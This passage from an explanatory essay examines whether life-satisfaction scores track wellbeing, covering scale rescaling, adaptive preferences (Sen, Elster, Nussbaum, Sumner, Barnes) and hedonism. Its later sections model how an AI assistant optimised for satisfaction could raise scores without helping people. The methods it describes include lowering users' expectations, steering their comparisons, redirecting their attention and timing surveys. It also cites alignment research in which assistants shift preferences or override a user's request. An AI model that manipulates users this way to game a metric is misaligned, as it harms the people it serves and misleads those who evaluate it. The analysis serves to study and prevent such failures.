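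A stretched scale should shrink every effect by the same proportion, but these effects changed by different proportions. The effect of losing a job fell by about half, from roughly −0.6 to −0.3, and the effect of moving in together also clearly fell. There was weaker evidence of a fall in the effect of a new relationship. The effect of separation stayed about the same. The effect of a partner's death grew by 17%, with a margin of error running from a fall of 37% to a rise of 72%, which only just includes a fall of 35%.

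The calculation also assumes that the events matter as much as they used to. Moving in together may be less of a milestone than it was in 1991, and losing a job may be less frightening when jobs are easier to find. Harrison accounted for local unemployment and how common single people were, and the average effect still fell. He regards other social explanations as possible but ad hoc. Still, moving in together and losing a job seem more likely to have changed in meaning than the death of a partner, whose effect didn't shrink.

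Another of Harrison's results counts against the usual explanation of rescaling. If people stretch their scales because they are richer and want more, controlling for income should remove much of the shrinkage, but it didn't. He concludes that if rescaling is happening, something other than rising material hopes is causing it, perhaps comparisons on social media.

Finally, the method can detect whether the scale has stretched, but not whether it has shifted up or down. If the bottom of the scale had moved down by about four points while the steps widened, Germans would be no more satisfied than in 1991. Harrison therefore treats the size of the 50% correction as uncertain. His results are reasonable evidence that Germans' lives or their use of the scale has changed, but much weaker evidence that Germans are happier.

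Researchers could apply the same test to Prati and Senik's American result. If the scale stretched by a factor of 2.4 between 1959 and 2008, as they estimate, the measured effect of losing a job should have fallen by more than half over those years.

### Whether we can rank averages at all

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more general objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Even if people never change how they use the scale, we know only that an 8 is better than a 7, not by how much. The ranking of two averages can depend on the size of those gaps.

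Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half answer 3 and half answer 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first town looks more satisfied. But suppose each step above 6 stands for twice as much satisfaction as each step below it. An 8 then counts as 10, the second town averages 6.5, and the ranking reverses although nobody has changed their answer. A ranking holds however the steps are spaced only if, for every score on the scale, the higher-ranked group has at least as large a share of people at or above that score. If everyone in the second town answered 5 or less, for example, no change in the spacing could put it ahead.

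Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that such reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. According to Prati and Senik, Kaiser and Vendrik concluded that people treat scales with more than three options as roughly evenly spaced. Experiments with measurable quantities also suggest even spacing. In one study, people who matched ages to labels from "young" to "old" divided the span into equal stretches of about 15 years. People who rate their own height on a vague scale also space their answers evenly.

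The philosopher Michael Plant gives a reason to expect this. People answering a vague question usually want to be understood, so they look for the interpretation others would most naturally choose, and the obvious one is that the steps on the scale are equal.

Height and age are easier to judge than a whole life, so this evidence is indirect. It makes large reversals unlikely, such as a reversal of the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied. But when two averages are as close as those of the two towns, modestly uneven steps can reverse the ranking. Steps above 6 need to be worth only a little over one and a half times the steps below it. Even if the steps stay equal, comparisons over time can still mislead, because the ends of the scale can move.

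### What a recovered score is worth

Fabian thinks researchers mistake rescaling, which he calls "scale norming", for adaptation because they too readily assume that people's scales stay fixed. He gives the example of a woman with long Covid who knows her life is worse than it was, although her score doesn't show it. He also thinks adaptation is less automatic than researchers suppose. One person he interviewed spoke of getting over the grief of not having a child and finding another outlet, such as emergency foster care. This person might give the same score as the woman with long Covid, even though only this person has rebuilt something.

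Official appraisal would value a rise in life satisfaction scores the same whether people feel better, expect less or use the scale differently. Suppose a programme for injured workers raises their scores from 5 to 7 for two years, a gain worth about £52,000 each under HM Treasury's method. If the workers feel as good as they did before their injuries, the programme has clearly restored some of their wellbeing. If they only use the numbers differently, it has achieved nothing, and an AI counsellor that had the same effect would deserve no credit. If they have come to expect less, they really are more satisfied, though they feel no better from day to day. Whether they are also better off depends on what makes a life go well, and correcting the scale can't settle that.

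## Why contentment may not show that a life is going well

If the injured roofer has truly come to be satisfied with less, his 7 is an honest answer. But his back still hurts and he still can't climb a ladder. Amartya Sen argued that such contentment doesn't show that a life is going well, though he had much harder lives in mind. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) rejects the idea that a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill is doing well just because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made him satisfied with his lot.

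### Sen's argument

Sen developed the point in two books, *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) and *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). His argument has four steps:

1. People who live with lasting hardship often adjust their feelings and desires to what they can get.
2. A person who has adjusted to being hungry, ill or under somebody else's control is still badly off.
3. A measure based only on feelings or desires therefore understates the hardship.
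4. What we owe people depends on how badly off they are, so such a measure should not decide it.

Sen doesn't think people are foolish to adjust. *Critique of Alternatives* (Crocker, 2008) quotes his best-known passage on the subject, in which a beggar, a landless labourer and a dominated housewife take pleasure in "small mercies" and suppress their suffering because they have to keep going. Sen objects to treating their loss as small just because they have found a way to live with it. People who expect disappointment can also stop wanting things that luckier people want with confidence. Sen thinks this shows a lack of hope, not that they don't value those things.

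The evidence for step 1 is mixed. Germans who fell into poverty stayed less satisfied for years, and Sen's most famous example, the 1944 survey of widows near Calcutta, was about health, not satisfaction. But the argument doesn't require everyone to adjust, or anyone to adjust completely. Suppose the same hunger lowers one man's satisfaction score by three points and another's by only one, because the second has learned to expect little. An official who helps the lowest scorers first will choose the first, though both men are equally hungry.

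Philosophers disagree most about step 2. Sen supports it with two objections to measures of happiness and desire. One is that they leave out a person's physical condition. Hunger lowers a happiness score only if the hungry person minds it, so someone who is used to being underfed may score as high as someone who eats well, even though a doctor could quickly tell them apart.

The other charge is that these measures neglect what the person values. Sen thinks someone can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it. The roofer may be satisfied with his life and still think, after careful thought, that being able to work on roofs is worth a great deal. Desires are a better guide than happiness to what people value, since people often want things because they value them. But Sen thinks what matters is what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection", and people who have given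 up hope may not reflect that way.

This second charge still applies to life satisfaction, even though respondents judge their lives instead of reporting a feeling. They aren't asked whether they would defend the standard they compare their lives with. A woman who compares her life with her mother's may give it an 8 and still believe that neither of them had the schooling a person ought to have.

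Sen also points out that satisfaction can play two roles. It can be what makes a life good, or it can be a way of ranking other things, such as the goods a person owns. The two roles can lead to opposite conclusions about the same life. Suppose a woman had no water tap in 1960 but has one today, and that her satisfaction with and without a tap would be as follows.

| | In 1960 | Today |
|---|---|---|
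| With a tap | 8 | 6 |
| Without a tap | 7 | 5 |

In both years she would be more satisfied with a tap than without one, so if we use satisfaction to rank goods, her life has improved. But her actual satisfaction has dropped from 7 to 6, so if satisfaction is what makes a life good, her life has got worse. Researchers who track her score over the years will record the drop, while those who ask whether she would give up the tap will record the improvement.

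### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster made a related argument in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so a measure of satisfied wants will show no loss if somebody fences them off. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, a desire or judgement that has shrunk to fit what is available. Elster objected to the fox's preference because it came about through a process the fox neither chose nor noticed. He did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, so on his view the cause of contentment matters as well as its level.

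The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has applied the idea to women. Her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* begins with a story by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore, in which a woman recalls a doctor who was upset by the dirty women's quarters of her house. The doctor assumed that the women suffered constantly, but she explains that they rarely thought of themselves as deprived, because people with little self-regard don't experience neglect as an injustice. In a passage that Crocker quotes, Nussbaum therefore wants to know how long people live and how many of their children die, as well as whether they think they are healthy.

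### What people are able to do and be

Sen proposed judging lives by what people are able to do and be. He calls a person's actual achievements, such as being well nourished, being able to read or appearing in public without shame, "functionings", and the real opportunity to achieve them "capabilities". Functionings differ from possessions, because a man with a parasitic disease may eat more than his neighbour and still be worse nourished. *Sen on well-being* (2011) explains that a person's wellbeing is found by weighing their functionings. Sen considers happiness a very important functioning, but only one of many. It is difficult to settle who should choose the weights. Sen leaves this to public discussion, while Nussbaum defends a fixed list that she wants countries to include in their constitutions. If people who have adjusted to hardship choose the weights, they may give little weight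 to what they have learned to do without, and the result can then hide their deprivation, as contentment can.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists believe that a person's wellbeing consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain, so they reject step 2. If the roofer feels as good as he did before his injury, they would say he is as well off. He may still have a complaint against an employer who gave him a faulty ladder, but that complaint is about justice. Hedonists can accept this because, as Sumner (1992) points out, a theory of what is good for a person is logically separate from a theory of what has ethical value. They can therefore agree with Sen that the contented labourer deserves better, and disagree only about whether he is badly off.

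Hedonists also have an explanation for why most of us find this hard to accept. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, suggests that we struggle to imagine the life of a truly happy slave. We picture the fear and exhaustion that real slaves suffer, and judge that life instead of the one in the example. This may explain part of our reaction. But it is also a reason to doubt confident claims that the happy slave is doing well, since nobody can imagine that life very clearly.

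Patients' own choices are better evidence against the hedonist. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (2008), the economist George Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel describe a study of people with a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into a bag on the abdomen. Their moods were similar to those of people without one. But when researchers asked them to imagine having ten years to live and say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels, the median answer was 18 months. The median patient therefore considered 102 months without a colostomy as good as 120 months with one. If only pleasant feeling mattered, each month without it would have to feel about 18% better to justify that trade (120 ÷ 102 ≈ 1.18).

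A hedonist can reply that the patients overestimated how much happier they would be. This is plausible, because the dialysis patients who rated their moods for a week may have made the same mistake. Loewenstein and Ubel report a relevant experiment in which participants thought about good and bad events in their own past and whether their feelings about them had lasted. In an earlier study, this exercise had led people to rate life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But in their experiment, it had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions.

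This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people want to be healthy for reasons other than their mood. The participants were imagining the conditions, and the exercise may have corrected only part of their mistake. A hedonist can also say that people often want things that don't make them better off. But then the hedonist has to accept that if more people had paraplegia, it would do little harm to wellbeing once they had adapted. Loewenstein and Ubel think few people would believe that.

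Hedonism also gives less support to life satisfaction scores than it might seem to. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore judging policies by how people actually feel, and consider measuring this by having people reconstruct their day. If the roofer is satisfied only because he expects less, and feels no better from day to day, a hedonist would agree with Sen that he is still worse off.

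### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher Wayne Sumner wanted to keep satisfaction as the basis of wellbeing without counting the contentment of Sen's labourer. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that satisfaction counts only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous.

Petersen explains the first condition with the story of a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner was stealing from the company. On Sumner's view, the businessman's satisfaction doesn't count because it rests on false beliefs about things that matter to him. A person can be well informed without knowing everything about their life, as long as learning more wouldn't change how they rate it.

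The autonomy condition deals with Sen's examples of the beggar and the housewife. Sumner thinks they have never had the chance to form their own values, because other people have lowered their standards through indoctrination or exploitation. He doesn't claim that their values are wrong. If a person is well informed and shows no sign of having been indoctrinated or exploited in this way, Sumner accepts their answer. This is an attractive compromise, because it lets the roofer who has thought hard about his new life rate it himself, and rejects only the ratings that somebody else has distorted.

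Petersen objects that the information condition excludes too much. Suppose a man points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that it was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on Sumner's view it didn't make you worse off. This is a good objection to Sumner's condition as a complete theory of wellbeing, but a weaker one to using the condition to test whether to trust a life satisfaction score, because ten seconds of terror will seldom determine how someone rates their whole life.

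The autonomy condition faces a harder problem. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* points out that it is difficult to sort people's sound attitudes from their flawed ones and still give them the final say on how their lives are going. Suppose the beggar says he is satisfied both with his life and with how he came by his values. If we overrule him, he no longer has the final say, but if we don't, anyone who has been indoctrinated thoroughly enough will count as autonomous. Sumner didn't fully work out what autonomy requires, so we can't tell from his theory when to overrule someone.

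Even with a precise condition, we might know not to trust the beggar's 7 but not know whether to replace it with a 5 or a 2. If a statistical office deleted every answer that failed the condition, it would have no scores for the people Sen was most worried about.

### Believing what disabled people report

Sen's argument allows outsiders to overrule what people say about their own lives, which disabled people have experienced. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the "mere-difference" view, on which a disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) resists the idea that disabled people who are content have merely adapted to a bad situation. Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's reminder that most people in the 1950s found it obvious that being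 gay was worse than being straight, just as outsiders may now find it obvious that disability is bad.

This objection is serious because accusations of adaptive preference can easily become circular. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair says her life is good, and a critic calls this an adaptive preference. If the critic's only reason is that life in a wheelchair must be bad, the critic has assumed what her answer was meant to help us find out.

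There is also some evidence that people with serious illnesses aren't just pretending to be satisfied. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease. Half were told that their clinic was calling, and the other half thought that university researchers were surveying people in the area about life satisfaction. Both groups reported similarly high satisfaction. The patients might still have overstated their satisfaction to both kinds of caller, but they weren't doing so only because the survey was about their illness.

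Other evidence makes it harder to treat all disabilities alike. The household panels showed that satisfaction often stays lower after a severe disability. If we believe patients when they report good moods, we should also take seriously the colostomy patients who said they would give up 18 months of life for a cure. None of this refutes someone who has been deaf from birth and says that deafness has not made her life worse.

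Sen's labourer differs from the woman in the wheelchair in ways that matter. We have independent evidence that he is underfed, and his contentment is convenient for his landlord. Sen, quoted by Crocker, remarks that severe inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". The woman's answer contradicts what most people around her believe, so social pressure is less likely to explain it.

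The town council might still cite her answer as a reason not to build a ramp at the library. The council would be wrong, because she is entitled to enter the library even if her life is as good as she says. So in her case we can accept Sen's conclusion, that satisfaction should not decide what we owe people, without accepting step 2.

A similar dispute concerns people in poverty. The development researcher David Clark surveyed poor South Africans about what makes a good life. In *Sen’s Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being* (2005), he says we should take such answers at face value unless there are clear grounds for believing that something has distorted them. Crocker considers this too trusting and would rather have communities examine their values together. Clark's rule seems the better starting point for most surveys, because it requires anyone who wants to dismiss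 an answer to find evidence that it was distorted.

### Combining feelings and choices

Loewenstein and Ubel agree with Sen that feelings alone can't guide policy, but they don't think the solution is simply to give people what they choose. One of their examples is a choice between two operations for colon cancer:

| Out of 100 patients | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cured without complications | 80 | 80 |
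| Cured with a complication | 0 | 4 |
| Die | 20 | 16 |

The four complications, each of which affects one patient in 100, are a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, occasional abdominal pain and a wound that takes a year to heal. More than 90% of people say they would prefer any of these to death, so the second operation should suit them better. Yet most people choose the first. Loewenstein and Ubel think people give too much weight to the small chances of a complication. A government that followed their choice would let four more patients in every 100 die.

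Measuring feelings would avoid that mistake, but it would miss other things people care about. In another study, people compared imaginary patients who died at 70 after a month in intensive care. Three quarters of participants would shorten a patient's healthy life in at least one case to make that last month better. The median trade was about seven months for a single improvement, such as less pain or more support for the family. If only moment-to-moment feeling counts, seven months of ordinary life is a lot to give up for one better month. The trade may show that people care about how a life ends, though people who misjudge operations may misjudge this too.

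Loewenstein and Ubel therefore propose combining the two. Patients should learn how people with a condition really feel and then decide for themselves, for whatever reasons they like. For public decisions, such as where to build roads, a random sample of citizens could hear from experts about how people feel in different circumstances, take their time discussing the options and recommend a policy. The panel might decide that freedom or knowledge matters even when it makes nobody happier.

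This fits Sen's view fairly well, since he also values happiness but does not think it is all that counts. The main weakness is that the people who inform the panel can influence it. Loewenstein and Ubel acknowledge that patients choose differently depending on whether they read about the risks or the benefits first, and that vivid stories from other patients can make them ignore better statistical evidence.

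### When the party being judged caused the adjustment

Suppose a care home pays its manager according to how satisfied the residents are. The lift is broken, so people on the upper floors can't get to the garden, and their average satisfaction score is 5. The manager could repair the lift, or the staff could spend a year gently telling residents that people their age shouldn't expect to go outside, and praising those who have stopped asking. If both approaches would raise the average to 7, the score gives the manager no reason to prefer the repair, and talking is cheaper. An AI system that talks to people every day could have a similar choice.

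A hedonist would ask how the residents' days feel. If they are as bored as before and have only stopped expecting the garden, the manager has done nothing for them. If their days are more pleasant, the hedonist has to give the manager credit and can criticise the method only as unjust. The hedonist may be right about wellbeing, but then a separate rule is needed to stop the manager from lowering people's hopes, because doing so wouldn't reduce the satisfaction score.

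Sumner's autonomy condition deals with this case more directly, since the manager has helped to set the standard by which the residents judge the home. The condition works well if the staff bullied or lied to the residents. It is less clear how it applies if a kind nurse encouraged them to accept old age, sincerely believing this would make them happier, because that is neither coercion nor exploitation and may not be indoctrination. To apply the condition, an inspector would also need to know what the staff had said, which the residents' scores don't record.

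Barnes's argument gives an inspector reason to take a resident seriously as an authority on her own life when she says she is happy indoors, but it doesn't excuse the manager. In another paper on disability, Barnes (2009) makes clear that her view doesn't imply that causing a disability is permissible. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu doubt that she can explain why it would be wrong, and Barnes answers in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that they misunderstand what the mere-difference view commits her to. We can think that a deaf person's life is as good as a hearing person's and still think it wrong to deafen someone without their consent. Similarly, a resident can be content without the garden even though the manager had no right to talk her out of wanting it.

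The manager's influence also makes the resident's answer poor evidence that the home is run well. When the woman in the wheelchair says that her life is good, we have no reason to think that someone who gains from her contentment taught her to say so, but we do have reason to think this about the resident. The resident's answer may still accurately reflect how she feels.

Loewenstein and Ubel's approach holds up best, as long as the manager doesn't control the discussion. A panel of only long-standing residents might have absorbed the staff's low expectations, and a panel briefed by the manager might hear mostly about the cost of lifts. It would be better to include people who had just moved in or had lived in other homes, and to have someone else present the evidence. The panel might still decide to leave the lift broken, for example if repairing it would mean losing the night nurse.

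## How an AI could raise satisfaction scores without improving lives

The care home's manager could raise the residents' satisfaction by repairing the lift or by persuading them to stop wanting the garden. A small model shows when persuasion would work better. It is only an illustration, simple enough to check by hand, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Let x be a person's circumstances and r the standard they compare them with. Both start at 0, and the life satisfaction score is

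score = m + b(x − r) + c·x.

Here m is the person's usual score, say 7. The number b is how strongly the score responds to the gap between circumstances and the standard, and c is how strongly it responds to circumstances whatever the standard. (In an earlier formula c stood for circumstances themselves, but here it is just a number.) The standard also follows circumstances, moving a fraction L of the way towards them in each period:

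new r = old r + L(x − old r).

A period might be a few days for a small pleasure and a year for a bereavement. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which students chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object. Within three days, their happiness with the sticker fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale.

To begin with, let b = 1, L = 0.5 and c = 0. With c at zero, people eventually adapt to everything.

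### Sudden and slow losses

Suppose a man's closest friend moves abroad, which permanently lowers his circumstances by 2 points. His satisfaction score falls from 7 to 5. In each period, the standard he judges his life by then moves halfway towards his new circumstances, so the gap between the two shrinks from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. By the fourth period he reports a score of 6.75, although his friend is still abroad.

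Now suppose he loses his friends gradually instead. He spends more and more evenings with an AI companion, and his circumstances get worse by 0.1 in every period. Each time, half of the existing shortfall disappears and a new 0.1 is added:

new shortfall = 0.5 × old shortfall + 0.1.

The shortfall grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and then 0.175, but it can never exceed 0.2, because at that point he gets used to as much each period as he loses. After 20 periods he has lost 2 units, as much as when his closest friend moved away, and his score is 6.8. After 50 periods he has lost 5 units, and his score is still 6.8. A large survey could detect a drop of 0.2, but the drop would look the same whether the decline had stopped or was continuing.

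### Better circumstances or a lower standard

An assistant can raise a score from either side of the gap. Suppose it helps a tenant get her damp flat repaired, which improves her circumstances by 1 for good. Her score rises by 1 at first, then by 0.5, 0.25 and so on as she gets used to a dry flat. If we count a one-point gain for one period as 1, the total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

If a period is a year, that is 2 WELLBYs.

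Suppose instead that the assistant leaves the damp alone and persuades her that the flat is good for the area, which lowers her standard once, by 1. Her score is again 1 higher at first, then 0.5 and 0.25 higher as her standard drifts back up, and the gains again total 2. In general, both totals are b ÷ L. Because the scores are the same in every period, a system optimised for them will do whichever takes less effort. The repair might take weeks of letters to the landlord, while the persuasion might take a few sentences.

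The difference grows if the aim is to keep the score high. To hold the tenant at 8, the assistant has to restore the half point that fades each period. If it does this by improving her life, her circumstances must be 10.5 units better by the twentieth period. If it lowers her standard instead, it only has to push the standard back down by 0.5 each period, which regular conversation might be enough to do, and the standard never has to be more than 1 unit below her circumstances.

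Persuading someone to expect less won't always be easier than helping her. A chatbot could find a benefit the tenant didn't know she could claim and fill in the form in ten minutes, whereas talking someone out of a long-held hope may be slow or may fail. But persuasion may also have a larger effect than the model predicts. Lowered standards recover in the model, but if they stayed low, the gain in satisfaction would be permanent.

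### When people adapt only partly

Setting c to zero exaggerates the problem, since people often adapt only partly. If c = 0.25, a permanent one-unit improvement raises the score by 1.25 at first and by 0.25 in the long run, which is 80% adaptation by the formula used for the German panel.

Repairing the flat now adds 0.25 to the tenant's score in every period, on top of the gain that fades. Lowering the standard still gives only the gain that fades. The table shows the total gain by number of periods counted.

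| Periods counted | Repair, c = 0 | Repair, c = 0.05 | Repair, c = 0.25 | Lower standard, any c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 |

With c = 0.25, the repair is the better choice over 20 periods unless it costs more than three and a half times as much as persuasion, but over four periods it is better only if it costs less than about one and a half times as much. Whether the score rewards real help therefore depends on c and on how long the developer keeps measuring.

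Slow losses also lower satisfaction scores eventually. With c = 0.25, the man who sees less and less of his friends scores 0.7 points below his usual level after 20 periods and 1.45 points below it after 50.

The size of c probably differs between parts of life. German men who had been out of work for at least five years were still about two thirds as far below their usual score as in the first year, so c would be about twice b. Widows' scores recovered almost completely, so c would be close to zero. An assistant optimised for satisfaction would have a good reason to help a man find work, but much less reason to spare him a loss from which his score would recover.

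A similar formula appears in research on artificial agents. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers agents that choose their own goals by maximising

value − (1 − α) × expected value.

Once the agent's expectations are accurate, only α × value remains, so α plays the same role as c. Gershman wants such formulas to be hard to game by self-deception, because an agent that sets its own rewards could otherwise make everything rewarding. Users' satisfaction scores would have to be hard for someone other than the user to game.

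### What an assistant could do

An assistant could also change how a person uses the scale. To include this, we subtract k, which measures how far the person has moved the whole scale up:

score = m + b(x − r) + c·x − k.

If the tenant starts to call her life an 8 when she used to call the same life a 7, k is −1 and her score is one point higher. Nothing in the model moves k back, so the gain adds up to 20 points over 20 periods. The repair adds only 7 points, even with c = 0.25. If an assistant could change her scale, that would raise her total score the most, though in practice the effect might fade.

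The table lists actions an assistant could take, based on the model. It also includes directing attention and choosing when to ask the question, which are not in the formula.

| Method | What the assistant might do | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectations | Tell a job-seeker that few people her age find better work | Until her standard recovers |
| Steer comparisons | Mention worse flats whenever she complains about hers | Until her standard recovers |
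| Redirect attention | Ask about her children whenever she brings up her job | While her attention stays there |
| Change the use of the scale | Describe an ordinary good week as an 8 in her mood diary | Until she uses the scale differently |
| Choose when to ask | Send the survey after a pleasant evening | For that answer only |

Redirecting attention can raise a satisfaction score because people weigh several parts of their lives when they rate the whole. Suppose the job-seeker would give her work a 4 and her family an 8. If she weighs both equally, she rates her life a 6. If she comes to give her family three quarters of the weight, she rates it a 7, although neither her work nor her family has changed. Choosing when to ask can raise the score without changing her view of her life. If she would answer 6, 7 or 8 on equally many days, a survey sent only on her best days gives an average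 of 8 instead of 7.

Most of these methods don't require lying. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that an AI optimised for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, because inflated confidence helps them stick to a treatment or train for a marathon. They would therefore make honesty a limit that no good outcome can outweigh. But an honest assistant could still choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as a clinician does. The honesty limit guards well against comforting lies but does little to stop an assistant from lowering someone's standards, for example by truthfully telling them that other flats in the street are damper than theirs.

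### Why nobody has to intend it

Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant every month and keeps the one whose users report higher life satisfaction six weeks later. In one test, the winning version happens to ask about home slightly more often when users complain about work, and its users score 0.05 points higher, a difference the company can easily detect with a million users. After many such tests, selecting for the score may have made the assistant very good at changing the subject, even though no engineer asked for that and the assistant has no plan to do it.

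Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar effect in simulations of systems that choose what to show users. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them, so a system can increase engagement by moving users towards the easier ones. A system they trained to maximise long-term engagement moved its simulated users' preferences towards a single point. A system that considered only the next choice did the same, but less strongly.

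On a measure of unwanted preference shifts, the long-run system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. These results show how selection can produce influence, but not how much this happens to real people, which nobody had measured at the time.

Users' requests can hide an assistant's influence on them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a person's next request to an assistant may partly reflect its earlier replies, and that a harmful pattern can develop even when the user and the system both pursue apparently reasonable goals. If the assistant keeps turning the conversation to the job-seeker's children, she may stop asking for help with applications. Anyone reading the company's records would then think she didn't want that help. Such cycles don't always escalate, since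 friends, family and events also affect what people ask for.

### Systems that influence their own judges

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, usually assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general mathematical framework without that assumption. At each step, the AI's action affects both the situation and the person's state of mind. The same action can earn a high reward in one state of mind and a low one in another, so somebody has to decide which state of mind counts.

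One of their examples closely resembles the problem with satisfaction scores. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries raises it more than encouraging her to eat well would. The assistant therefore ignores her original request, and Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

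In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system scores −100 for showing him one. But seeing it also makes him like them, so the system scores +100 for each one after that. The total is zero after two steps, and from the third step on, the system scores higher than if it had left him alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts:

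- **Judging each step by the person's state of mind at the time** rewards the system for converting Bob, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.
- **Judging everything by the final state of mind** rewards the conversion even over a single step. They compare this to the usual training of language models on people's ratings.
- **Judging by the initial state of mind** protects Bob, but can trap people in wants they have good reason to give up. It can also push a man who dreams of being a poet into a life he would hate.
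- **Acting only in ways that every state of mind the person could reach would rate at least as highly as inaction** rules out harmful influence. In Bob's case, it also rules out doing anything.

The other four have similar faults. They depend on how the person would have changed without the AI, rule out any influence on that change, cover only the next step, or treat one state of mind as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. A developer who surveys users' life satisfaction after six months relies on a state of mind that the assistant may have influenced during that time.

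Measuring for longer doesn't reliably solve this. In the satisfaction model, a longer period favours repairing the flat because the lowered standard recovers. But Carroll and colleagues prove that planning further ahead can also favour influence. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, the AI's actions have fully predictable effects, and it can move the person from the first state to the second but not back. If the second state allows a higher average reward than the AI could ever get without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person. Longer measurement therefore helps if improvements outlast the influence, and makes the problem worse if the influence is permanent. It also helps when influence backfires, as when misleading headlines attract clicks at first but make readers lose trust in the site.

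In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) extends the concern about the cellist to a whole economy, in which AI does much of the thinking work and can become very effective at satisfying wants it helped create or narrow. Ruan would ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still change their aims. Those questions would reveal a problem with Alice's assistant if it had made her less able to reconsider her diet. But Ruan's argument is conceptual and has no equations, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be.

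In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on Carroll and colleagues' framework. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. They also separate what the AI does from how it presents choices and asks for feedback, because asking can change what people prefer. Their system would try to improve wellbeing within limits on how far it may shift preferences and beliefs, how much conflict it may cause between a person's wants and values, and how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back.

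These limits allow more useful help than inaction does. But the test of looking back uses the person's final preferences, which the AI may have changed. The cellist's tutor would pass it after turning her into a contented listener. Her protection would depend on the limits on how far preferences may shift, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how strict those limits should be.

Carroll and colleagues model one user at a time, but standards also spread between people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis to populations, where the connections between people also matter. If an assistant persuades half the tenants in a building to accept damp, the others may start to think damp is normal, even if they never use the assistant.

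### What a lowered standard costs

Standards also push people to look for something better. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They gave agents a reward of the form

w1 × outcome + w2 × (outcome − expectation) + w3 × (outcome − aspiration),

which resembles the satisfaction model with two standards instead of one. If we treat the reward as the agent's happiness, these agents were less happy than agents that received only the outcome. But they learned faster and did better at the actual task in a wide range of settings, partly because comparison pushed them to explore.

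In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define an agent's happiness as how much better things turn out than it expected. An agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero. An agent with expectations fixed low enough is happy at every step, but it has no reason to do anything sensible. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0 forever, or lose 1 once and then earn 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never accepts the loss, so it doesn't discover the higher reward.

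Artificial agents are much simpler than people, so these results only suggest what might happen to the job-seeker. If she believes that few people her age find better work, she may stop applying. Her lower standard may raise her score for a while, but her circumstances will be worse than they could have been. The simple model omits this harm because it assumes that a lower standard has no effect on x. The harm will eventually lower her score if c is large, but may never do so if c is close to zero.

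### When changing a standard is good help

The best objection to this is that people often need a different standard for judging their lives. A teacher may rate his life a 4 because no lesson he gives is ever good enough. If a therapist helps him judge himself less harshly and his score rises to 6, she has helped him, even though his job is the same. Helping the roofer with the injured back accept what he can't change may be the best anyone can do for him.

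Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the main benefit of a system, as with therapy chatbots and educational assistants. Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that influence is unavoidable and that societies rightly shape some preferences on purpose, as when they treat addiction or teach children fairness. The simulations by Dubey and colleagues also support the therapist's approach. Their agents did worse when aspirations rose too high, and they stayed dissatisfied without doing any better when the options were all very similar.

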